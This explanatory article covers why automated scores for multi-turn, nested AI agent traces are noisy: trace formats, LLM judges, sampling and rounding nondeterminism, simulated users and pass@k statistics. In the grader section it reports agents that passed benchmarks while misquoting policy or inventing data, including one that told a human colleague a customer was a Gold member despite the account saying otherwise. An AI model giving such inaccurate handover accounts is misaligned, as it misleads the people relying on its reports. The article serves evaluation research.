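# Automated scoring of multi-turn, nested agent traces: why the results are noisy

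## Agent runs, traces and automated graders

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. That software, the scaffold, builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and controls when the run ends. Agents answer customers' questions, repair software and search the web. To evaluate an agent, developers give it a set of tasks, record what it does and score the records automatically, using either test code or another language model as a judge. The share of tasks the agent passes becomes its published score, which helps people decide which model to deploy and whether a change to an agent helped.

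These scores are noisy because the same agent takes a different path each time it attempts the same task, and the grader also makes errors. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that when each agent ran a software-repair benchmark ten times, the score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, as much as many of the improvements that papers report.

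### A refund in two turns

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's support agent hands the order lookup to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own prompt and tools. The sub-agent searches the order database and reports that the kettle cost $40 and arrived 20 days ago. The support agent then reads the refund policy, which allows refunds for 30 days after delivery and requires the customer's consent before issuing one. The support agent offers to refund $40 to the original card. The customer agrees, and the agent issues the refund and replies that the money is on its way.

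All of this is one run: one attempt by an agent at one task, from first prompt to end. The stored record of a run is its trace. For the refund, the trace might look like this:

```
refund_conversation
├── invoke_agent support_agent        turn 1: customer asks for a refund
│   ├── chat                          decides to look up the order
│   ├── invoke_agent order_lookup     sub-agent
│   │   ├── chat                      chooses a search
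│   │   ├── execute_tool find_order   kettle, $40, delivered 20 days ago
│   │   └── chat                      reports the order
│   ├── chat                          decides to read the policy
│   ├── retrieval refund_policy       30 days; consent needed
│   └── chat                          offers $40, asks for consent
└── invoke_agent support_agent        turn 2: customer agrees
    ├── chat                          decides to issue the refund
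    ├── execute_tool issue_refund     $40 to the original card
    └── chat                          tells the customer
```

Each line is a span, one recorded operation such as a model call or a tool call. Spans can contain other spans. The `order_lookup` span is the parent of the three child spans indented beneath it. Fourteen spans is an ordinary size for a trace. The 148 agent traces in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contain 1,987 spans, about 13 each.

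Many tools store traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, every span carries its own ID, the ID of its trace, start and end times, a status and a list of attributes. Every span except the root span at the top also carries its parent's ID, and those parent IDs alone define the tree. The labels `chat`, `invoke_agent`, `execute_tool` and `retrieval` come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an extension for AI systems that was still in development in April 2026.

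Some of the format's defaults affect trace scoring. A span's status stays "unset" when the operation finishes without an error, so a mistaken $400 refund would have the same status as the correct $40 refund, provided the payment tool ran. Recording the text of messages is optional, and if a developer leaves it off, the trace contains all fourteen operations but little of what the models read or wrote.

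A step is one action by the agent together with the response it gets. The support agent takes five steps: it delegates the lookup, reads the policy, asks for consent, issues the refund and replies. The sub-agent takes its own steps within the first one. A turn is one exchange between the agent and a user and may contain many steps.

Published work does not use these words consistently. *AgentAtlas* (2026) defines a turn as one agent action plus the observation it returns, which is a step in the sense above. Some frameworks for coding agents count each model call as a turn and others count each stage of a pipeline, so *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) avoids comparing turn counts between them. The meaning of "trace" also varies. Arize's *Signals, Spans, Traces, and Sessions* describes a convention in which each user turn is a separate trace and a session ID links the turns of a conversation.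 Under that convention, the refund run would be two traces. A judge given only the second trace would have the payment but not the policy lookup behind it, unless the recorded prompts repeated the earlier messages.

### Why a run is harder to score than an answer

A single model call has one prompt and one answer, and a grader can assess the answer by itself. In a run, the input to each step depends on the steps before it. Bjarnason and colleagues write this down for scaffolds that only ever add to the conversation. At step k the model receives a context Cₖ containing all prior messages, it generates a response Gₖ, and the environment returns a result Rₖ. The next context is therefore

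Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ⊕ Gₖ ⊕ Rₖ

where ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end. Everything the agent wrote, and everything its tools returned, becomes part of what it reads next.

Suppose `find_order` had returned the customer's previous purchase, a $60 toaster. The agent would check the policy for the toaster, offer $60 and refund $60, and each step would be reasonable given the one before. A grader that looked only at the refund step would find nothing wrong. The sub-agent makes this worse, because the support agent receives its report but not the search results behind it.

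The task also has more than one correct solution. The agent could have read the policy before looking up the order. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives this as a typical case, since calls that only read data can often be made in any sequence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. *AgentLens* (2026) replaces the single reference path with a tree that merges at least two successful runs, so a new run can match any known solution, but the tree still has no branch for a valid path that none of those runs took.

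Checking only the final result does not fully avoid the problem. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a run on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent works on an airline's or a shop's database. The customer wanted to cancel a ticket, but the airline's rules did not allow it. The agent correctly refused and offered her a new booking for $186, which the rules allowed. She accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could book, and the run passed. If the booking had gone through, the run would have failed, because the check treated any change to the database as an error.

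Finally, an early mistake may not matter by the end. If the sub-agent first reports the toaster and the support agent notices that the customer asked about a kettle, a second search can correct the error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 traces containing errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the traces where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. These figures do not establish that recovery caused the success, since easier tasks may allow both. But they show that a grader cannot fail every run that contains a mistake, because some runs succeed even without recovery.

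How easily an agent can correct a mistake depends on the kind of step. In mathematical reasoning it can often go back and correct a line, but *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that failed tool use often has irreversible effects. For example, an agent that looks up the wrong order loses only a few seconds, but it may be unable to recover money it sends to the wrong account.

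### Graders, outcomes and processes

A grader is the test code, language model or person that scores a run. Anthropic's guide describes the trade-offs. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A language model can handle open-ended work and free text, but its verdicts vary and developers need to calibrate it against people. Human experts provide the standard for that calibration, but they are slow and expensive.

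An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a run. The simplest kind, a single-call judge, receives its evidence in one prompt and returns its verdict in one response. *Evaluation*, the documentation for Mozilla.ai's any-agent library, describes a more elaborate kind, an agent that can use tools to inspect parts of a trace or search the web. It lists this kind as the most flexible, slowest and most costly of its automated options.

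Any of these graders can score the outcome, meaning the state of the world when the run ends, or the process, meaning the steps the agent took to get there. What an agent tells the user is not the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the refund run the checks could be:

| Grader | Outcome | Process |
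|---|---|---|
| Test code | The payment database shows one refund of $40, for the kettle, to the original card | The agent read the policy before calling `issue_refund` |
| LLM judge | The refund in the database settles what the customer complained about | The agent described the policy correctly and had clear consent before paying |
| Person | The shop would stand by this result | Nothing in the trace looks wrong, including problems for which nobody wrote a check |

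Developers often combine code-based graders with language-model graders. In Anthropic's example for a refund task, code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund processed and the customer's identity verified, while a language model assesses whether the reply is empathetic, clear and based on the policy the agent retrieved.

Scores can change a great deal depending on whether the grader judges the outcome or the process. Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench four times per task and used a GPT-5 judge to check the full transcripts for violations such as misquoting the policy or inventing data. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation. In the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking (68% against 61%), but when runs also had to be free of violations, Kimi-K2-Thinking led by 27% to 16%.

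In one of these runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but transferred the case to a human colleague with a summary in which it described the customer as a Gold member. The run passed because the benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. The colleague might well have paid compensation because of that summary.

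The researchers themselves read all 131 flagged runs from the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them, which is good evidence that the violations were real. They did not report a similar reading of the runs the judge had passed, so it is unclear how many violations it missed. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents and had the lowest rate of violations, so it may have been somewhat lenient toward its own work.

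Process scores also depend on how strict the rules are. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 (83%) Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. But across all the Claude traces, most violations were of a single formatting rule, which forbade the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same message. Breaking this rule need not affect the customer, so the 83% figure is not the share of customers the agent served badly.

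### Noise and bias

Scores can contain two kinds of error, which need different remedies. Suppose a judge grades the refund trace ten times on whether the agent was "sufficiently empathetic", with no further guidance, and passes it six times and fails it four times. This variation between verdicts is noise. If the judge's long-run pass rate is 60% and its readings are independent, the standard error of the average is about 15 percentage points for ten verdicts and about 1.5 for a thousand. Averaging more verdicts reduces the noise in the score, and a clearer question also helps.

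Now suppose the judge's prompt contains an old version of the policy, with a limit of 14 days rather than 30. The kettle arrived 20 days ago, so the judge fails the run all ten times. This kind of consistent error is called bias. If the agent handles 100 refunds correctly and 25 of them fall between day 15 and day 30, the judge wrongly fails those 25, and the measured success rate is 75% however often the developer repeats the test.

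Test code can be biased in the same way. To decide whether a run succeeded, τ-bench resets the database, runs a reference solution on it for comparison, and does not restore the agent's version afterwards. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) used a separate scoring program that read the database after the reference solution had run, so it scored that solution instead of the agent's work. It recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 runs, but the corrected rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by 24 to 34 points and changed which agent ranked first, so the error had also distorted the comparison between agents. τ-bench's own score was unaffected because τ-bench captures the agent's result before the reset.

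Bias can also push a score down. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce certain results exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%.

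Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, treats evaluation as a chain of dependencies, in which a weakness at one point can invalidate the conclusions that rest on it. For a score based on traces, the chain runs

task → run → trace → judge → average

and each link can add error. The task may be unclear, for instance if it does not say whether the 30 days start at purchase or at delivery. The run may go well on one attempt and badly on the next. The trace may lack the messages that would explain a payment. The judge may waver, or may be consistently wrong. The average may rest on so few runs that luck decides it, and adding runs reduces the noise from the earlier links but leaves their bias in place.

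## Where the randomness in a run comes from

A support agent that handles the same complaint about a broken kettle twice will usually produce two different traces. It might read the refund policy before offering a refund in one run, and offer the refund first in the other. Part of the difference comes from the model, whose word choices are partly random. The computers running the model can also round the same calculations differently each time. Tools can be slow or fail in some runs. In tests, another language model often plays the customer, and its messages also vary between runs.

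### Token sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

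pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the sub-agent has just reported the $40 kettle and the support agent has two plausible ways to continue. At temperature 1, it has a 60% chance of reading the policy and a 40% chance of offering the refund straight away. With the same scores, the chances are 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5, and 55% and 45% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the chance of the more likely option approaches 100%, so "temperature 0" has come to mean always taking the token with the highest score, also called greedy decoding.

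Even a small chance of sampling a less likely token at each position adds up over a long text. If the most likely token had a 99% chance at every position, a 1,000-token reply would consist entirely of most likely tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. Agent runs are often much longer, so two sampled runs almost never contain the same text.

A developer can try to get the same text twice by setting the temperature to 0 or by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of draws. Both methods rely on the model computing the same token scores every time, but these scores often vary.

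### Rounding and server load

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Take a format that keeps three significant digits, and add 1230, 4 and 4:

```
(1230 + 4) + 4  =  1230 + 4  =  1230
1230 + (4 + 4)  =  1230 + 8  =  1240
```

When each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds down to 1230, so adding 4 twice leaves the total unchanged. Adding the two fours together first gives 1238, which rounds up to 1240. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three decimal digits of precision, and computing each token score requires many additions.

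One common explanation for why the order of addition would change between identical requests is that a graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of calculations at once and adds the results in whatever order they finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the order to how the processor schedules its work. Horace He disputed this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). He ran the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU 1,000 times and got the same result down to the last bit. According to He, the calculations that produce a model's answer normally avoid operations whose order depends on which part of the processor finishes first.

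According to He, the variation comes from server load. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the fastest way to do the arithmetic depends on the batch size. With a large batch, each processor core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. This moves the brackets in the sum, as in the example above. The user can't control how many other people are using the server, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores at 9:00 and 9:05.

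Usually this doesn't change which token is chosen, because the most likely token is much more probable than the next. But sometimes two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. Greedy decoding then picks a different word, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

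To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 in "New York City". The lab then replaced the arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that differences in batch size caused the variation, at least on a single kind of hardware.

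Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware, running four small models at temperature 0 in twelve set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or fewer than three problems. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. The answers varied far more than the accuracy. On the larger test, over 90% of them diverged at some point between set-ups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding.

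Rounding matters less once sampling is on. With a temperature of 0.7 and 64 attempts per problem, the same model's average AIME score varied by 0.4 points across set-ups in bfloat16 and by 0.7 points in FP32. Since FP32's higher precision did not reduce the variation, most of what remained probably came from random sampling.

### What repeatable output costs

Computing in FP32 takes about twice the memory and twice the time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge. Batch-invariant routines also slow generation. In He's test, a server took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after some tuning.

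Making one user's output repeatable can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of eleven requests in which only one needed repeatable output, but all eleven had to use the slower routines, and the server's total throughput fell by 56%. Later designs are faster. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary fast routines but pads the batches so that the order of operations stays fixed, and it reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant serving.

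By September 2026 two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, had a mode meant to make output repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) tested both while varying the batch size, the way the server divided long prompts and whether it reused earlier calculations. Each mode still produced different token scores for the same input in some cases, though a different score does not always lead to a different token. These differences matter especially for agents, because an agent sends a growing conversation back to the model at every step and servers commonly reuse earlier calculations on it. Moving to another kind of GPU can also change the output, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a system that restricts the arithmetic further to prevent this.

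All of these methods require control of the server. A developer who uses a model through a company's API generally cannot choose the batch size or the hardware, so some variation remains even at temperature 0.

### Tools and the environment

Even if the model writes the same requests, its tools can return different results. A website may change overnight, or a search service may refuse a request because the agent has sent too many. In the refund run, `find_order` might take two seconds on one attempt and time out on the next. If the scaffold retries the call, the customer may never notice, but if it passes the error to the agent, the agent may apologise and hand the case to a human colleague.

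How much such failures count depends on the scoring rules. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents on research questions with a limit of 120 seconds per question and scored every timeout as a wrong answer. That is reasonable for a user who would have given up by then, but it also means that a temporary slowdown at the model's provider lowers the agent's score.

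Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured these effects by running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer, and changing only the memory and processor limits. Under the strictest setting, the system shut down a task's environment whenever it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even for a moment, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. With no limits, such errors ended 0.5% of attempts, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

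Most of that gain came from the extra memory letting the agent use methods that had been impossible before, rather than from preventing crashes. When Anthropic raised the limits to three times the recommendation, errors fell to 2.1% but the success rate stayed within the noise, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. When the limits were raised further, errors fell by another 1.6 points and success rose by almost 4. For example, one task requires fitting a statistical model, and some agents begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under tight limits the machine runs out of memory during the installation, whereas an agent that writes the mathematics itself can still succeed.

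A resource limit adds noise because brief spikes in memory use end some runs but not others. In every run, it also favours agents that use fewer resources, which biases any comparison between agents that two companies tested under different limits. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until both set-ups are known to match. The effect varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench, where agents repair software, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

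Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slowed the model's API. They did not measure this formally, but they recommend spreading runs over several days. Sometimes tasks are left out of a run. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. If the missing 23 were harder than average, the resulting scores were too high.

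### Simulated users

In τ-bench and similar benchmarks, a language model plays the customer and receives private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. Its messages can vary between runs because of sampling and floating-point rounding, just as the agent's can. If the simulated customer mentions a delivery date in one run but not in another, the agent faces a different task in each run.

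The simulated user also makes mistakes, and estimates of how often vary widely. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), reviewers read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both user and agent. They found user errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail conversations and 6% of telecoms conversations. The telecoms customer could act only through a fixed set of tools, such as a switch for airplane mode, which left less room for error. *AURA* (2025) checked 50 airline conversations from the original τ-bench and found that the user departed from its instructions in 11, though this did not always affect the result. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports the lowest figure, with a serious user error in only 4 of 194 conversations.

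*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports much higher rates. An LLM judge found errors that affected the result in 18% to 52% of conversations, depending on which models played the user and the agent. These figures depend on the judge as well as the simulators, so they do not show that simulated users have become worse. When GLM-5.2 was the agent in the retail tasks, an LLM judge attributed 36 failed runs to the simulated user and 23 to the agent. In most of those 36 runs, the user ended the conversation too early. The user's failures fell to 12 when its general instructions were in English instead of Japanese.

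Some of the simulated user's mistakes make the agent's task easier. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a simulated customer who gave a name and phone number in the opening message, although the instructions were to wait until the agent asked. Revealing information too soon was the most common error in the study. It had little effect on whether the agent passed, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it got full marks without doing part of the work. According to an LLM judge, the simulated user violated its instructions in some way in 24.4% of successful runs. Jain and Sandhu checked only a small sample of the judge's decisions.

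Jain and Sandhu also kept the agent fixed, as GPT-5.5, and had seven different models play the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Each combination ran only once per task, so luck accounts for some of the range, but with 375 tasks it is unlikely to explain 15 points. In a similar experiment in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4o agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. The effect remains even when the simulated replies are accurate. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), reviewers judged only 4 of 312 replies to be wrong, yet the same agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5.

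A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still be unlike a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. People wrote short messages more often than GPT-4o did (29% of messages against 1%) and were polite less often (15% against 49%). They also gave less information at the start and complained more when something went wrong.

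Seshadri and colleagues found that the error did not always go in the same direction. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in five attempts with a simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of the five attempts. The first gap is probably exaggerated, because an agent can fail five times through bad luck and would then do better on a new attempt with anyone. The study also used only 18 tasks.

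One remedy is to check the simulated user for errors before scoring the agent. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that talk on the phone, uses automatic judges to look for these errors and reruns any conversation that contains one. Across four agents, 12.0% of conversations needed a rerun, nearly all because the simulated user had strayed from its instructions. This check catches a simulated customer who hangs up too soon, but it would not catch one who is unrealistically patient in every conversation, because the instructions don't forbid patience.

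### Removing, replaying and averaging

A developer can try to remove a source of randomness, record it and play it back, or leave it in place and average over many runs. The options differ by source:

| Source | Remove | Record and replay | Average over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Yes, with temperature 0 | Yes, by storing the model's replies | Yes |
| Rounding and server load | Largely, on the developer's own servers | Yes, by storing the model's replies | Yes, if all agents run under similar conditions |
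| Tools and environment | Partly, with local databases, saved web pages and fixed limits | Yes, until the agent makes a call that is not in the recording | Random failures yes, different resource limits no |
| Simulated user | Only with a fixed script | Yes, until the agent says something new | Varying replies yes, habits such as excessive patience no |

Replay can only return results recorded in the original run. A recording of the refund run contains the result of looking up the kettle by order number. If a new version of the agent searches by email address instead, the recording contains no result for that search. A simulated environment that calculates its responses, such as τ-bench's database, can handle the new search. Recordings are more useful for finding out why a particular run failed.

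Removing randomness can also hide how often an agent fails. Suppose the support agent handles the kettle correctly in 70% of runs at the temperature the shop uses. With every source of randomness removed, it follows one path and either passes every time or fails every time. The developer might mistake ten identical results for a precise measurement, but they amount to a single observation and don't show the paths that would fail for other customers.

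An agent's behavior at temperature 0 may not be typical of its behavior at higher temperatures. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one software-repair agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Testing it at temperature 0 would therefore underestimate how well it performs when deployed at 1.0. For another agent, Devstral-2, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0 made no significant difference. Scores still varied from run to run at temperature 0.

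For this reason, Yuan and colleagues recommend using random sampling over several runs and reporting error bars when the budget allows, and using FP32 when a developer can do only one greedy run. For simulated users, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people to check whether the agents still rank in the same order.

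## How small differences change outcomes and benchmark scores

Most differences between two runs of the same task are harmless. If the support agent writes "I'm sorry about the kettle" in one run and "Sorry to hear that" in another, the customer still gets $40 back. But sometimes a small difference leads to a different tool call, and one run fails where the other succeeds. The more tasks this affects, the more a benchmark score changes when a developer repeats the test.

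Bjarnason and colleagues measured both where runs separate and how much scores change. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in open-source software, with unit tests to check each repair. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two scaffolds, R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it, and nano-agent, a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote themselves so that none of the models could have trained on it. Each of these six agents ran every task ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the temperature its model's developers recommend, between 0.2 and 1.0, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

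### Where runs diverge

Researchers compared runs of the same task token by token and recorded the first position where the text differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Runs still differ at temperature 0 because small rounding differences change the output. Lowering the temperature to 0 delayed the first difference by only a few dozen tokens, and runs typically separated within the first 1% of the trace. The agent's input at each step includes the whole conversation so far, so the difference stays in its input until the run ends.

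Agents can still do similar work when their wording differs early in a run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them.

In one case, though, two runs had opposite outcomes. The task was to change Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of its `Paginator` class, which divides long lists into pages. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice in nano-agent at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. At token 94, run A continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and run B with "Let me check the Django source code". Run A then searched a single file, while run B searched the whole directory and read more of the surrounding code. Run A failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place,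 which broke the file's syntax. Run B put it in the right place and passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the change of wording, which is plausible, but a single pair of runs can't establish it. In run A, the agent found the correct file but later made the mistake that caused it to fail, when it edited the code. By then, the runs differed in many other ways. A stronger test would restart the agent many times from token 94 with each wording. If it succeeded in 50% of runs with one wording and 55% with the other, the wording would matter little.

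### Scores from repeated runs

If an agent attempts every task once, the share it solves is its single-run score. Ten runs of each task gave ten such scores for each agent and temperature. The gap between the lowest and the highest was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% at temperature 0.6. The means and standard deviations were:

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
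|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The standard deviation was sometimes higher at temperature 0 and never lower. This is only weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, because each standard deviation comes from just ten scores and could easily be off by 25%. Some differences in the table are far too large to be noise. For example, Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym.

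The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points depends on the number of repeats. On average, ten draws from a bell curve span about three standard deviations, and a hundred span about five. The standard deviation doesn't grow this way, so it is better for comparing studies.

With few tasks, one unlucky run can create an apparent improvement. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on a family of five tasks, and one led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole lead came from one task, where an unusually low score by the other configuration created a gap of 0.300. After three runs of each configuration, the two scored the same on that task every time, and the overall lead was 0.0035.

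### pass@k and pass^k

A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever repair passes the tests needs only one success, so the appropriate measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When a shop uses an agent for refunds, each customer's request gets one attempt and a mistaken payment may be hard to recover, so the appropriate measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

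Suppose an agent attempts each of N tasks m times and solves task i in cᵢ of those runs. The standard estimators are

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ [C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In words, the estimators consider every possible group of k runs and count the groups that contain at least one success, or only successes.

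For example, an agent might solve a task in 6 of 10 runs. With k = 2, the ten runs form 45 pairs. The four failures form 6 pairs with no success, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/45 = 0.87. The six successes form 15 pairs in which both runs succeed, so pass^2 is 15/45 = 0.33.

Counting pairs of different runs gives an unbiased estimate of pass^2. Squaring the observed success rate, which gives 0.6² = 0.36, also pairs each run with itself, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is. If the true success rate is p, squaring the observed rate overestimates pass^2 by p(1 − p)/m on average, or 0.024 here.

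For k = 1, the pass@k formula gives the average success rate over all runs. Some papers report only the first attempt, which ignores the information in the other runs. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write software and operate it on screen, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on its first attempt, for a reported pass@1 of 37.9%. It solved ten tasks on all three attempts, and another six on the second attempt after failing the first. It therefore solved at least 16 tasks, or 55%, on its second attempt.

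In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Extra attempts helped most for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, which rose 24.9 points from a pass@1 of 35.4% to a pass@5 of about 60%. A user gets that gain only if they can tell which attempt succeeded.

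These figures also show how success is distributed across tasks. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, all three figures would be 34.4%. The actual results lie between these extremes. The agent's score varies because of tasks with mixed results in five attempts. Their share is the difference between pass@5 and pass^5, which is 37.4% for this agent.

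### The variance of a single-run score

Let pᵢ be the chance that the agent solves task i in one run, and let Xᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Since Xᵢ² = Xᵢ, the variance of Xᵢ is

E[Xᵢ²] − E[Xᵢ]² = pᵢ − pᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The single-run score is the sum of the Xᵢ divided by N. If the runs on different tasks are independent, their variances add, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

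Var(score) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N²

A task adds the most variance to the benchmark score when the agent solves it half the time (0.25/N², where N is the number of tasks), and none when the agent always or never solves it.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks in a 500-task benchmark, and always or never solves each of the other 300. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of the number of tasks solved is 200 × 0.25 = 50. The variance of the benchmark score is then 50/500² = 0.0002, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' study was 1.5 percentage points.

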